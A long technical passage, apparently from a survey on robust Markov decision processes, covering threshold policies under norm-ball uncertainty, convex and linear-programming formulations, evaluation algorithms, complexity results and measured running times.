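The adversary's side of the problem gives a shorter derivation. The penalty is the most that an adversary can take from the expected value by lowering each $Q(a)$ by an amount $\rho(a)$, with $\|\rho\|_p\le\sigma$. The expected value is linear in the policy and linear in $\rho$, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. The minimax theorem therefore allows the two players to move in either order:

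$$\max_{\pi_s}\min_{\|\rho\|_p\le\sigma}\langle\pi_s,Q-\rho\rangle=\min_{\|\rho\|_p\le\sigma}\ \max_a\,[Q(a)-\rho(a)] .$$

On the right, the adversary moves first and tries to make the best remaining action as bad as possible. To bring all actions down to a level $x$, it must lower every action worth more than $x$ by $Q(a)-x$, and it can leave the others alone. The lowest level it can afford satisfies

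$$\sum_{a:\,Q(a)>x}\big(Q(a)-x\big)^p=\sigma^p .$$

The left-hand side falls as $x$ rises, so the equation has exactly one solution when $\sigma>0$. This threshold is also the worst-case value of the best action distribution.

For $1<p<\infty$, the adversary's best reply to a policy lowers each action value in proportion to $\pi(a\mid s)^{q-1}$. At the optimum, these reductions must equal $Q(a)-x$. Since $(p-1)(q-1)=1$, the policy is

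$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \big(Q(a)-x\big)^{p-1}\ \text{ if } Q(a)>x,\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Kumar and colleagues call this a threshold policy and call $Q(a)-x$ the advantage of the action. Entropy regularisation instead makes each action's probability proportional to an exponential of its value, so even a very bad action has some probability of being chosen.

Suppose two actions have values 1.0 and 0.9, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=2$. The threshold is 0.6, because $0.4^2+0.3^2=0.5^2$. The advantages are 0.4 and 0.3, so the policy is $(4/7,\,3/7)$. Its nominal value is about 0.957, its penalty is about 0.357, and its worst-case value is 0.6. Always taking the first action gives a worst-case value of only $1.0-0.5=0.5$.

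The adversary's best reply lowers the value of both actions to exactly 0.6. Against those errors, any mixture of the two actions would do equally well. But if the policy moved away from $(4/7,\,3/7)$, the adversary could choose different errors and lower the policy's value below 0.6.

A third action worth 0.5 would get no probability. One worth 0.65 would get about 6 per cent, and the threshold would rise slightly to 0.602. To find which actions to include, rank them by value and add them one at a time. The $k$-th action belongs in the mixture if

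$$\sum_{i<k}\big(Q(a_i)-Q(a_k)\big)^p<\sigma^p .$$

For $p=2$ with $k$ actions included, the threshold is

$$x=\frac1k\left[\sum_{i\le k}Q(a_i)-\sqrt{k\sigma^2+\Big(\sum_{i\le k}Q(a_i)\Big)^2-k\sum_{i\le k}Q(a_i)^2}\ \right].$$

The algorithm printed by Kumar and colleagues has the squares under the root in the wrong place and would give about $-0.11$ in the example. The equation they derive it from is correct.

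### How the norm changes the mixture

With a 1-norm ball, the exponent $p-1$ is zero, so every action above the threshold gets the same probability. The threshold is then the largest value of

$$\frac{Q(a_1)+\dots+Q(a_k)-\sigma}{k}$$

over the number $k$ of top actions. With an infinity-norm ball, the penalty is $\sigma$ for every policy, so taking the best action is optimal. For action values of 1.0 and 0.9 and $\sigma=0.5$, the results are as follows.

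| Ball | Worst-case value | Best action distribution |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 0.7 | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |
| $p=2$ | 0.6 | $(0.571,\,0.429)$ |
| $p=4$ | 0.538 | $(0.675,\,0.325)$ |
| $p=\infty$ | 0.5 | $(1,\,0)$ |

For $1<p<\infty$ and $\sigma>0$, the best distribution is unique because the $q$-norm is strictly convex on the set of action distributions. With $p=1$, it is unique unless some action's value equals the threshold. For example, with action values of 1.0 and 0.5 and $\sigma=0.5$, every policy that takes the better action at least half the time is optimal, with a worst-case value of 0.5. With $p=\infty$, the best distribution is unique unless several actions tie for the highest value.

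### How much randomising is worth

For any finite $p$, randomising helps exactly when the gap between the two best actions is smaller than $\sigma$. With $n$ actions, the gain over the best single action is at most $\sigma(1-n^{-1/p})$, reached when all actions have the same value.

Each of these solutions is for one state with $v$ held fixed. The optimal robust value function must equal the threshold in every state at once, and both $Q$ and $\sigma$ depend on that function. Repeating the update for all states converges to it, because the maximum over policies of robust Bellman operators is still a monotone contraction.

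An example is the two-state process with a discount factor of 0.5, known transitions and a Euclidean reward ball of radius 0.2 in each state. In state 1, the nominal rewards of the two actions differ by 2, so the best policy always takes action $a$. In state 2, the actions have equal values, so the best policy takes each half the time. Its robust value is about $(2.629,\,0.688)$, compared with $(2.6,\,0.6)$ for always taking $a$. Since the two actions in state 2 are identical in the nominal model, the whole gain comes from assuming that one ball bounds both of their reward errors.

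Randomising can also be hard to justify to the people affected. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatments, where a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator. Anyone who needs a deterministic policy can give every action its own budget, with the full radii $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$. A deterministic policy has the same penalty under separate budgets as under a shared one, so the best policy under separate budgets is also the best deterministic policy under the shared budget.

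This works because an sa-rectangular set always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. When each action has its own budget, the worst-case update is the average of the actions' worst-case values, weighted by the action probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the policy can put all its probability on the action with the highest worst-case value. If several actions tie, any mixture of them is also optimal.

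### Stationary policies and convex sets

Grand-Clément proves that a policy that remembers the past cannot do better than the best stationary one if the uncertainty set is closed, bounded, convex and s-rectangular. Under these conditions, the optimal return is also the same whether the policy or the model is chosen first, as in the one-state problem. Balls of valid models meet these conditions.

Without convexity, memory can help. In a three-state example from Grand-Clément's notes, a process alternates between a starting state and either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. From the starting state, one action leads to the good state with probability $\theta$, and the other with probability $1-\theta$.

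Suppose $\theta$ is known to be either 0 or 1 and never changes. A stationary policy can guarantee reaching the good state only half the time, which gives a return of about 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy with memory can choose its first action at random, observe the next state and pick the right action from then on, for a return of about 4.29. If $\theta$ can be anything between 0 and 1, the adversary can set it to 0.5. There is then nothing to learn, and no policy can guarantee more than about 2.37.

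For evaluating a stationary policy, replacing a set by its convex hull changes nothing. Here, it changes the best guaranteed return.

### Where convexity fails

For a fixed policy, the robust Bellman operator is concave, so the constraints $v\le T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v$ define a convex set. Choosing the policy as well puts a maximum in front:

$$(T^{\mathcal U}v)(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\,(T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v)(s).$$

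The optimal robust value is still both the smallest vector with $v\ge T^{\mathcal U}v$ and the largest with $v\le T^{\mathcal U}v$. Neither description directly gives a convex program, even for sa-rectangular sets, as Zhong and Ye (2026) explain in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision*.

The constraint $v(s)\ge(T^{\mathcal U}v)(s)$ requires that, for every action, some model in the set gives that action a value of at most $v(s)$. A solver must therefore choose the transition row as well as $v$, and the constraint contains their product.

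The constraint $v(s)\le(T^{\mathcal U}v)(s)$ requires that some action be worth at least $v(s)$ under every model. If the action in each state is fixed and the uncertainty set is a polyhedron, the feasible vectors also form a polyhedron. But a vector is feasible if at least one choice of actions satisfies the constraint in every state, so the feasible set is a union of polyhedra, one for each deterministic policy, and need not be convex.

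*On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2022) gives a small example of an operator that is neither convex nor concave. The example has two states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.8, and each transition probability may change by up to 5 per cent of its nominal value. The table shows the update in state 1 at points along a straight line between two value functions. It omits the first action, which is never best.

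| Value function | Second action, worst case | Third action, worst case | Robust update |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\,4)$ | 13.465 | 12.024 | 13.465 |
| $(3,\,3.2125)$ | 13.525 | 12.499 | 13.525 |
| $(5.5,\,2.425)$ | 13.524 | 12.875 | 13.524 |
| $(8,\,1.6375)$ | 13.519 | 13.244 | 13.519 |
| $(10.5,\,0.85)$ | 13.514 | 13.614 | 13.614 |

The points are equally spaced, so the value of a convex function at any point could not exceed the average of the values at its two neighbours. The value at the second update is 13.525, above its neighbours' average of 13.495, so the function is not convex. This happens because the worst transition row changes when the two states swap order. The function is not concave either, because the switch from the second action to the third puts the value at the fourth update at 13.519, below its neighbours' average of 13.569.

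Treating the action probabilities as variables does not remove the problem, because the constraint $v\le T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v$ then contains products of $\pi(a\mid s)$ and $v(s')$. Ordinary planning avoids these products by using the occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ as the variable. This also works when only the rewards are uncertain. With a shared ball at each state, the program is

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_0(s,a)-\sum_s\alpha_s\|\mu(s,\cdot)\|_q$$

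$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a\mu(s,a)=\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P_0(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\quad\text{for all } s .$$

The objective is concave and the constraints are linear, so this is a convex program, and solving it gives the best policy exactly. In the two-state process, that policy has a return of about 1.659, the average of the two robust values above. When the transitions are uncertain, the constraints on $\mu$ are uncertain too, and this formulation no longer applies.

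### A convex program through regularisation

Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain a convex program for uncertain transitions by changing the problem slightly and then changing its variables. They first subtract a KL penalty with weight $1/b$ and reference policy $\nu$. For an sa-rectangular set with known rewards, the best regularised policy has the value

$$(\tilde T v)(s)=\frac1b\ln\sum_a\nu(a\mid s)\,e^{\,b\,m_a(v)},\qquad m_a(v)=r_0(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal U_{sa}}\langle P,v\rangle .$$

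The logarithm of the sum is a smooth approximation to the maximum over actions. This operator is still neither convex nor concave, but substituting $y_s=e^{\,b\,v(s)}$ turns the constraint $v\le\tilde T v$ into

$$y_s\ \le\ \sum_a\nu(a\mid s)\,e^{\,b\,r_0(s,a)}\min_{P\in\mathcal U_{sa}}\ \prod_{s'}y_{s'}^{\,\gamma P(s')} .$$

Each product is a weighted geometric mean raised to the power $\gamma$, which is concave. Minimising over models and then summing over actions preserves concavity, so maximising the sum of the $y_s$ is a convex program with one variable and two constraints per state.

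Both steps are necessary. Without the KL penalty, the substitution leaves a maximum of concave functions, which need not be concave. A squared Euclidean penalty on the policy does not turn the maximum into such a sum, and the substitutions Grand-Clément and Petrik tried with it did not produce a convex program.

The method also works for convex s-rectangular sets, where the minimum over models moves outside the sum. These sets include shared Euclidean balls of valid models.

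The solution is approximate, and with a uniform reference policy the computed value is at most $\ln|\mathcal A|/(b(1-\gamma))$ too low in any state. Making this error small requires a large $b$, which makes the numbers in the program very large because $b$ appears in the exponents. In the three-action example, the right-hand side of the constraint reaches $10^{32}$ with $b=5$ and $10^{66}$ with $b=10$, but the error bounds are about 1.1 and 0.55. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require a coefficient of about $10^{262}$ for the reward of 11, close to the largest number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent. Grand-Clément and Petrik present their program as a first step towards a tractable one.

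### An exact linear program for polyhedral sets

Zhong and Ye removed the approximation in October 2026. Their linear program gives the exact optimal robust value and all optimal stationary policies for sa-rectangular sets described by linear constraints with rational coefficients. These sets include 1-norm and infinity-norm balls of valid transition rows, but not Euclidean balls. The rewards may be uncertain too, and may depend on the same unknowns as the transitions.

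One could build a linear program by combining the evaluation programs of all deterministic policies, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhong and Ye instead encode the steps of robust policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to the actions that look best under the resulting values. The linear program contains a fixed number of rounds, each of which performs five steps:

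1. Find the robust value of the current policy by maximising the sum of the values under its evaluation constraints. A large constant switches off the constraints for actions that the policy does not take.
2. Compute the worst-case value of every action at those values.
3. Find the highest action value in each state.
4. Mark the actions that attain it. A precomputed lower bound on the gap between best and other actions lets a continuous variable act as a yes-or-no marker.
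5. Select the first marked action in a fixed order as the policy for the next round.

Linear programming duality replaces each minimisation over models with finitely many linear constraints. Each step has its own objective and uses the results of earlier steps. To combine the objectives into one, Zhong and Ye multiply them by decreasing powers of a very large number, so that no gain in a later step can outweigh a loss in an earlier one. The final policy does not appear in the objective, so it can be any mixture of the optimal actions.

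The program needs enough rounds to guarantee that policy iteration has finished. Let $T_\gamma$ be the smallest whole number $k$ with $\gamma^k<(1-\gamma)/2$. Each update multiplies the distance to the optimal value by at most $\gamma$. After $T_\gamma$ updates, the policy is too close to optimal to use the action that was furthest from optimal at the start, and it never returns to that action. Every block of $T_\gamma$ updates therefore rules out at least one action, until only optimal actions remain.

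With $A$ state-action pairs, $AT_\gamma$ updates are more than enough. The number of variables and constraints is at most proportional to $AT_\gamma N$, where $N$ is the total number of states, state-action pairs, and variables and constraints that describe the uncertainty set. For a fixed discount factor, this bound is polynomial in the size of the model.

The program can still be very large. The two-state process has four state-action pairs. With a discount factor of 0.5, $T_\gamma$ is 3, and the linear program has 13 rounds and 64 objectives to combine. With 100 states, 10 actions per state and a discount factor of 0.99, it needs 528,001 rounds. Running policy iteration directly is more practical because it can stop once it reaches the optimal value, whereas the linear program must include every round in advance. The result matters mainly because it settles whether an exact formulation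 of polynomial size exists.

That answer depends on keeping the discount factor fixed. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the number of rounds $T_\gamma$ grows slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each extra 9 in a discount factor such as 0.999 multiplies it by more than ten. Zhong and Ye show that if a linear program of this kind could be built in time that is also polynomial in the number of digits of $\gamma$, it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. Whether such an algorithm exists is a longstanding open problem.

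For s-rectangular sets, there is a different obstacle. Zhong and Ye construct a process with a discount factor of 0.5, a starting state that pays nothing, and two absorbing states worth 0 and 2. The adversary can choose either of two models for the starting state, or any mixture of them:

- Action $a$ leads to the state worth 0, and action $b$ to the state worth 2.
- Action $a$ leads to the state worth 2, and action $b$ back to the starting state.

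If the starting state is worth $x$ and the policy takes $a$ with probability $z$, the two models give values of $1-z$ and $z+(1-z)x/2$. The best policy makes these values equal, so $x=2/(4-x)$, which gives $x=2-\sqrt2\approx0.586$ and $z=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$.

All the numbers that define this process are rational, but its optimal value and its only optimal policy are irrational. A linear program with rational coefficients has a rational solution if its optimum is finite, so no such program can give these answers exactly. Evaluating a fixed policy with rational probabilities in the same process is still a rational linear program, so the irrational numbers appear only when the policy is optimised too.

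The adversary's set in this example is a polytope but not a norm ball. For shared 1-norm balls with rational data and radii small enough for the closed form to be exact, the threshold formula is piecewise linear with rational coefficients. The optimal value is then rational, so this argument does not rule out an exact linear program in that case.

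## Computing the robust value: solvers, iteration and measured cost

There are three main ways to compute the robust value of a fixed policy: passing the convex program to a solver, applying the penalised Bellman operator repeatedly, or running policy iteration for the adversary. If every model in the uncertainty set is valid, all three give the same vector. They differ in how much computation each step takes, how fast the error shrinks, and what kind of bound they give if stopped early. In this section, $n$ is the number of states.

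### Passing the program to a solver

With the closed form for zero-sum balls, the program is small. Its variables are the $n$ values, the centring constant $\omega$ and the norm bound $t$. For $p=1$ and 256 states, that makes 258 variables and 768 linear inequalities. The program is also linear for $p=\infty$ and is a second-order cone program for $p=2$. For any other $p>1$, the condition $\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_q\le t$ is equivalent to

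$$|v(s)-\omega|\le z(s)^{1/q}\,t^{\,1-1/q}\ \text{ for all } s,\qquad \sum_s z(s)\le t ,$$

with an extra variable $z(s)\ge0$ for each state. Each condition on the left describes a three-dimensional power cone, which several conic solvers accept.

Most of these solvers use an interior-point method, which solves one linear system per step. With dense transitions, a step takes about $n^3$ operations. In the worst-case theory for linear programs, each step multiplies the gap to the optimal objective by at most $1-c/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of inequalities and $c$ is a constant. In practice, a few dozen steps are usually enough.

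The gap applies to the weighted sum of the values. But a feasible vector is at most the robust value in every state, so if its objective is within $\delta$ of the optimum, its error at state $s$ is at most $\delta/\mu_0(s)$. The error can therefore be much larger than $\delta$ in a state with a small starting weight.

### A program for any polytope

The closed form can be too pessimistic when some perturbed rows have negative entries. If the uncertainty set is a polytope, linear programming duality gives an exact program of moderate size. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) presents this program for deterministic policies and sa-rectangular sets.

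Suppose the row $u$ for the chosen action at $s$ may be any vector with $D_su\le b_s$, where these inequalities include the requirements that $u$ be non-negative and sum to one. The adversary's problem at $s$ is a linear program, and its dual has one non-negative multiplier for each inequality:

$$\min_{D_su\le b_s}\gamma\langle u,v\rangle=\max_{w_s\ge0}\big\{-\langle b_s,w_s\rangle\ :\ -D_s^\top w_s=\gamma v\big\}.$$

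The solver can choose $w_s$ together with $v$, as it can with $\mu$ for norm balls, so the evaluation program becomes

$$\max_{v,\,w}\ \sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} v(s)+\langle b_s,w_s\rangle\le r(s,\pi(s)),\\ -D_s^\top w_s=\gamma v,\\ w_s\ge0\end{cases}\quad\text{for all } s .$$

If no state has more than $m$ inequalities, the program has at most $(m+1)n$ variables and $(2m+1)n$ constraints. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so robust evaluation over these sets can be too, even when the discount factor is part of the input. For a randomised policy, each action the policy can take has its own multipliers and its own equation, with $\gamma\,\pi(a\mid s)\,v$ on the right-hand side.

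The multipliers also show which limits affect the worst case. In the two-state process where the probability of moving to state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, the robust value is $(1.4,\,0.4)$ and the multiplier of the lower limit is $0.5\times(1.4-0.4)=0.5$. Raising that limit by 0.01 in one state would therefore raise that state's worst-case update by 0.005.

For 1-norm balls, the number of inequalities depends on how the polytope is described. Writing one inequality for every pattern of signs takes $2^n$ inequalities for $n$ states, which is over a million for 20 states. Suilen and Pérez instead add a variable for the size of each error, which keeps the number of inequalities proportional to $n$. In their formulation, up to the factor $\gamma$, the multiplier for the row sum is the centring constant $\omega$, the one for the budget is the norm bound $t$, and those for non-negativity form the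 vector $\mu$ that lowers the values in the dual form of the exact worst case. So generic duality and the dual norm lead to the same program.

The general program has the correct sign in the equation that links the multipliers to $v$, but the printed 1-norm version omits the minus sign. For a single state with reward 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the printed version would give a value of $2/3$ instead of 2.

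The exact program needs more variables than the closed form. With 256 states, a deterministic policy and separate 1-norm balls, the exact program in $\omega$, $t$ and $\mu$ has about 66,000 variables, while the closed form has 258.

### Iterating the penalised operator

The second method needs no solver. Starting from any guess $v_0$, it repeats the update $v_{k+1}=T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v_k$. With the closed form, each sweep over the states multiplies the nominal transition matrix by $v_k$ and subtracts the penalties. The multiplication takes about $n^2$ operations for dense transitions. All states share the same centred norm, so each sweep computes it once. Computing the norm takes time proportional to $n$ for $p=1$ and $p=2$, and for general $p$ a binary search finds $\omega$. Kumar and colleagues conclude that robust value iteration, which also improves the policy, has the same time complexity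 as non-robust value iteration for $p=1$ and $p=2$, and only logarithmic factors more for general $p$.

The robust operator over valid models is a contraction whose factor is the discount factor $\gamma$, so after $k$ sweeps the largest error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial one. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about 3 sweeps when $\gamma = 0.5$, 22 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 229 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

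This rate can fail when the closed form uses invalid rows. The absolute entries of the worst row $(-0.15,\,0.45,\,0.7)$ from the earlier example sum to 1.3, so near that example's value function the update can multiply errors by up to $1.3\gamma$, which exceeds 1 when $\gamma$ is above 0.77.

The unrestricted ball has a larger contraction factor, so its guaranteed convergence is slower. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.99, a deterministic policy and a Euclidean radius of 0.0005 (about half the permitted maximum), the bound rises from 229 sweeps per digit of accuracy to about 455.

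With valid rows, each sweep also gives lower and upper bounds on the robust value with almost no extra computation. Let $d$ be the smallest entry of $T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v_k-v_k$. Adding a constant to $v$ raises the update by $\gamma$ times that constant, so the vector $v_k+\frac{d}{1-\gamma}\mathbf 1$ satisfies all the program's constraints and is a lower bound on the robust value. Replacing $d$ with the largest entry gives an upper bound. Suilen and Pérez use these bounds to discard actions that cannot be optimal, but they work equally well for deciding when to stop an evaluation.

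In the two-state process with the uniform policy, a discount factor of 0.5 and zero-sum Euclidean balls of radius 0.1, sweeps from zero give

$$(0,0)\to(1,0)\to(1.225,\,0.225)\to(1.3375,\,0.3375)\to\dots$$

The robust value is $(1.45,\,0.45)$, and the error halves with each sweep after the first. But the second sweep raises both values by 0.225, so the lower and upper bounds already coincide at the exact value, $(1,0)+0.225/0.5$. Usually the entries rise by different amounts and the bounds converge gradually. This shortcut does not work for the unrestricted ball, because its penalty changes when a constant is added to every value.

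### Policy iteration for the adversary

The third method treats evaluation as the adversary's own decision process and applies Howard's policy iteration to it:

1. Choose any model in the uncertainty set, such as the nominal one.
2. Solve the linear system for the policy's value $u$ under that model.
3. In each state, find the rewards and transition rows that give the lowest update of $u$.
4. If the new model does not lower the update in any state, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new model.

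Solving the linear system takes about $n^3$ operations. Finding the worst-case transition rows for 1-norm or infinity-norm balls takes only about $n^2$, because the values need to be sorted only once for all states.

Each $u$ is the policy's value under a model in the set, so it is an upper bound on the robust value. Zhong and Ye show that the error shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ per step. Let $r',P'$ be the rewards and transition matrix of the new model for the policy, and $u'$ the new value. Step 3 cannot raise the update, so $u'\le u$. It follows that

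$$u'=r'+\gamma P'u'\ \le\ r'+\gamma P'u=T^{\pi,\mathcal U}u .$$

The new value therefore lies between the robust value and the result of an ordinary sweep from $u$, so one step of policy iteration gets at least as close to the robust value as one sweep does.

Policy iteration often converges much faster than the guaranteed rate for sweeps. For zero-sum balls with valid rows, the earlier rank-one formula reduces evaluation to the scalar equation $x=\kappa_q(v_0-xw)$, where $v_0$ is the nominal value. If $\kappa_q$ is differentiable at each iterate, policy iteration from the nominal model is Newton's method for this equation. For example, suppose there are three states with one action each, rewards of 3, 2 and 1, a nominal probability of 1/3 for every transition, and a discount factor of 0.9. Only state 2 has uncertain transitions, with a Euclidean radius of 0.3. The nominal values are $(21,\,20,\,19)$,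 and the robust values are about $(19.83,\,18.43,\,17.83)$. The largest error is 1.57 at the nominal model, 0.039 after one change of model and about 0.00002 after two. At their guaranteed rate, more than 100 sweeps would be needed to reach that accuracy.

For 1-norm and infinity-norm balls, the procedure can stop at the exact value because only finitely many worst rows are possible. For Euclidean balls, the procedure usually only approaches it.

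| Method | Cost of a step with dense transitions | Error after $k$ steps | If stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-point solver with the closed form | about $n^3$ | objective gap times at most $(1-c/\sqrt m)^k$ | a lower bound, if the vector is feasible |
| Sweeps of the robust operator | about $n^2$ | at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error | bounds on both sides |
| Policy iteration for the adversary | about $n^3$ | at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error, often far less | an upper bound and the model that gives it |

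### Exact evaluation in strongly polynomial time

The time bound for the dualised program depends on how many digits the data have. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the model, such as the number of states and actions. In 2026, several papers proved that policy iteration for the adversary is strongly polynomial for some norm balls if the discount factor is fixed and the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

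The infinity-norm came first. Behzadian, Petrik and Ho claimed in 2021 that a polynomial bound for it followed from known results on turn-based two-player games. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs*, found that it did not. The known conversion to such a game works only for sa-rectangular sets and needs one action for every corner of every uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Their proof, from January, avoids listing the corners and relies on a combinatorial lemma about sums of a fixed list of numbers with changing signs. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version shortly afterwards.

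Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues extended the result to 1-norm balls in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (May 2026). They track the total probability that the adversary gives to the states with the most extreme values. The gap between this total and its final level must keep halving. Because the sort-and-shift procedures produce only a few kinds of entry, the gap is a signed sum of fixed numbers, which limits how many times it can halve before it reaches zero.

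Zhong and Ye found a shorter argument with a much better bound. For 1-norm balls and for intervals, the worst row depends only on how the next states rank by value. Let $v$ be the robust value and $u$ the value under the current model. If $u$ ranks the states as $v$ does, the next model is the worst one and the search is over. Otherwise, let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which $u$ misorders a pair of states, that is, the largest $v(i)-v(j)$ among pairs with $u(i)\le u(j)$. Because $u\ge v$, such a pair satisfies

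$$v(i)-v(j)\ \le\ u(j)-v(j),$$

so $\Delta$ is at most the current error. They also show that the next error is at most $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.

Since the errors shrink geometrically, $\Delta$ more than halves every $T_\gamma$ steps, with the same $T_\gamma$ as in their linear program for optimal policies. $\Delta$ is always a difference between two entries of the fixed vector $v$, and the positive differences among $n$ numbers fall into at most $2n-3$ ranges of the form $[2^j,2^{j+1})$. Every $T_\gamma$ steps, $\Delta$ either moves to a lower range or becomes zero, so with at least two states, evaluation takes at most $(2n-3)T_\gamma+2$ steps. For 256 states and a discount factor of 0.5, the bound is 1,529 steps.

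| Result | Uncertainty sets | Order of the bound on steps, fixed discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues, January | infinity-norm balls | $n^4\log^2 n$ |
| Asadi and colleagues, May | 1-norm and infinity-norm balls | $n^3\log^2 n$ |
| Zhong and Ye, October | 1-norm balls and intervals, including weighted infinity-norm balls | $n$ |
| Zhong and Ye, October | weighted 1-norm balls | $n^4$ |

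The weighted 1-norm has a weaker bound because the worst row depends on the size of each difference in value, not only on the ranking of the states. The earlier example with unequal weights showed this.

These theorems are about deterministic policies, but the ranking argument also covers a randomised policy if each action has its own budget, because each action's worst row, and therefore the average of those rows, depends only on the ranking. The argument does not apply when the actions share a 1-norm budget, because the ranking does not determine how the adversary divides that budget among them.

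The strongly polynomial guarantee also cannot easily extend to all polytopes. Zhong and Ye turn an arbitrary linear program with a bounded feasible set into a robust process with one state, one action and a discount factor of 0.5. The reward can be half the objective at any feasible point, so the robust value equals the program's minimum. A strongly polynomial method for all such processes would therefore give one for linear programming, which is a longstanding open problem.

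### Why other norms lead to sums of roots

When $p$ is an integer greater than 1, the dual norm contains a root, and even a process with rational data can have an irrational value. A small process with Euclidean balls shows the effect. Give a set of absorbing states the values 2 and $-2$, and another set the values 2, 1, 1, $-1$, $-1$ and $-2$. Let one state lead to the first set and another to the second, each with equal nominal probabilities and a zero-sum radius of 0.1 over the states in its set. Both nominal averages are zero. The centred norms are

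$$\sqrt{4+4}=2\sqrt2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{4+1+1+1+1+4}=2\sqrt3 .$$

The worst expected next values are therefore $-0.2\sqrt2$ and $-0.2\sqrt3$. A starting state that leads to these two states with equal probability, with no rewards along the way and a discount factor of 0.5, has the robust value

$$-0.025\,(\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\approx-0.0787 .$$

Deciding whether this value is at least $-0.025\,\alpha$ for a whole number $\alpha$ means deciding whether $\sqrt2+\sqrt3\le\alpha$. Larger processes of the same kind produce sums with many roots.

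Asadi and colleagues build a similar three-layer process for every integer $p>1$. The dual exponent is $q=p/(p-1)$, so the norm turns a whole number $a$, suitably split among the absorbing states, into $a^{(p-1)/p}$. They also prove that comparing sums of these powers with a whole number is as hard as comparing sums of $p$-th roots. Deciding whether the exact robust value reaches a given threshold is therefore at least as hard as comparing a sum of $p$-th roots with a whole number. For $p=2$, this comparison is the square-root-sum problem, which had been open since 1976. When they wrote in May 2026, the problem had no known polynomial-time algorithm and had not been proved to be in NP.

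The problem's difficulty also has an upper limit. The conditions for an optimal row are polynomial equations and inequalities, so the whole question can be written as a formula stating that certain real numbers exist. Known methods can decide whether such a formula is true with a polynomial amount of memory, though not necessarily in polynomial time.

The difficulty arises only when a value is extremely close to the threshold. If the two differ by 0.001, a few digits are enough to separate them. But two sums of roots can be much closer than that, and it is not known whether a polynomial number of digits is always enough to distinguish them.

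For a fixed discount factor, the robust value is easy to approximate because the number of sweeps grows only in proportion to the number of digits required, and each sweep has to compute its roots only to that accuracy. An analyst who wants six decimal places therefore has no reason to avoid Euclidean balls. A small relative error is harder to guarantee when the value may be close to zero.

### Measured running times and iteration counts

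Derman and colleagues timed the evaluation of the uniform policy on their five-by-five grid, with the same radii for every state-action pair. The agent starts on a random square, and an episode ends when it reaches one of two rewarding squares, worth 1 and 10. Non-robust evaluation took 0.008 seconds. Robust evaluation took 0.02 seconds with the closed form and 54.8 seconds with an optimiser solving the adversary's problem at every update, which is 2,740 times as long.

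Asadi and colleagues counted iterations instead of seconds. They ran policy iteration in exact rational arithmetic on five families of processes with up to 256 states: grid worlds, inventory management, machine replacement, random processes, and a long chain designed to be difficult. The main experiments used a discount factor of 0.5 and a radius of 0.05, with 1-norm and infinity-norm balls. The counts stayed in the low double digits on the first four families, even at 256 states. On the chain, the number of policy changes grew in proportion to the number of states. The counts for the adversary's steps are totals over a whole search for the best policy, so evaluating one policy usually takes fewer. All of these counts were several orders of magnitude below the paper's worst-case bound. Other discount factors gave similar trends.

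Suilen and Pérez compared large linear programs with repeated small ones. Their uncertainty sets come from computing a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states of a process behave, and are not norm balls. The robust process has one state for every pair of original states, and the adversary chooses how to link the transitions of the two states. The original processes were versions of Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes, and had a discount factor of 0.9.

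| Grid | States in the robust process | Value iteration | Policy iteration with the dualised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 625 | 333 s | 15 s |
| 10 by 10 | 10,000 | 5,298 s | 392 s |
| 20 by 20 | 160,000 | no result within two hours | out of memory |

Both methods searched for the best policy. Policy iteration needed 6 to 8 rounds, compared with 143 for value iteration. It was 22 times as fast on the smallest grid and about 13 times as fast on the next. On the largest grid, its solver ran out of memory during the first evaluation on a machine with 32 GB. Value iteration uses less memory because it solves many small programs instead of one large one.

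### Is an optimiser a fair comparison?

The factor of 2,740 compares the closed form with a slow way of finding the worst row. If the sweeps on the five-by-five grid started from zero, the reported discount factor of 0.9 and stopping threshold of 0.001 imply at most about 90 sweeps. In that case, the optimiser took at least 24 milliseconds per state per sweep, for a problem with only 25 next-state values. Most of that time was probably overhead from a general-purpose routine.

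For 1-norm and infinity-norm balls, the sort-and-shift procedures are a stronger baseline. Asadi and colleagues give the time for an infinity-norm update as $O(n\log n)$ by sorting and $O(n^{3.5}L)$ by linear programming, where $L$ is the number of bits in the input. Ignoring constants and $L$, these bounds are about 116 and 78,000 for $n = 25$ next states.

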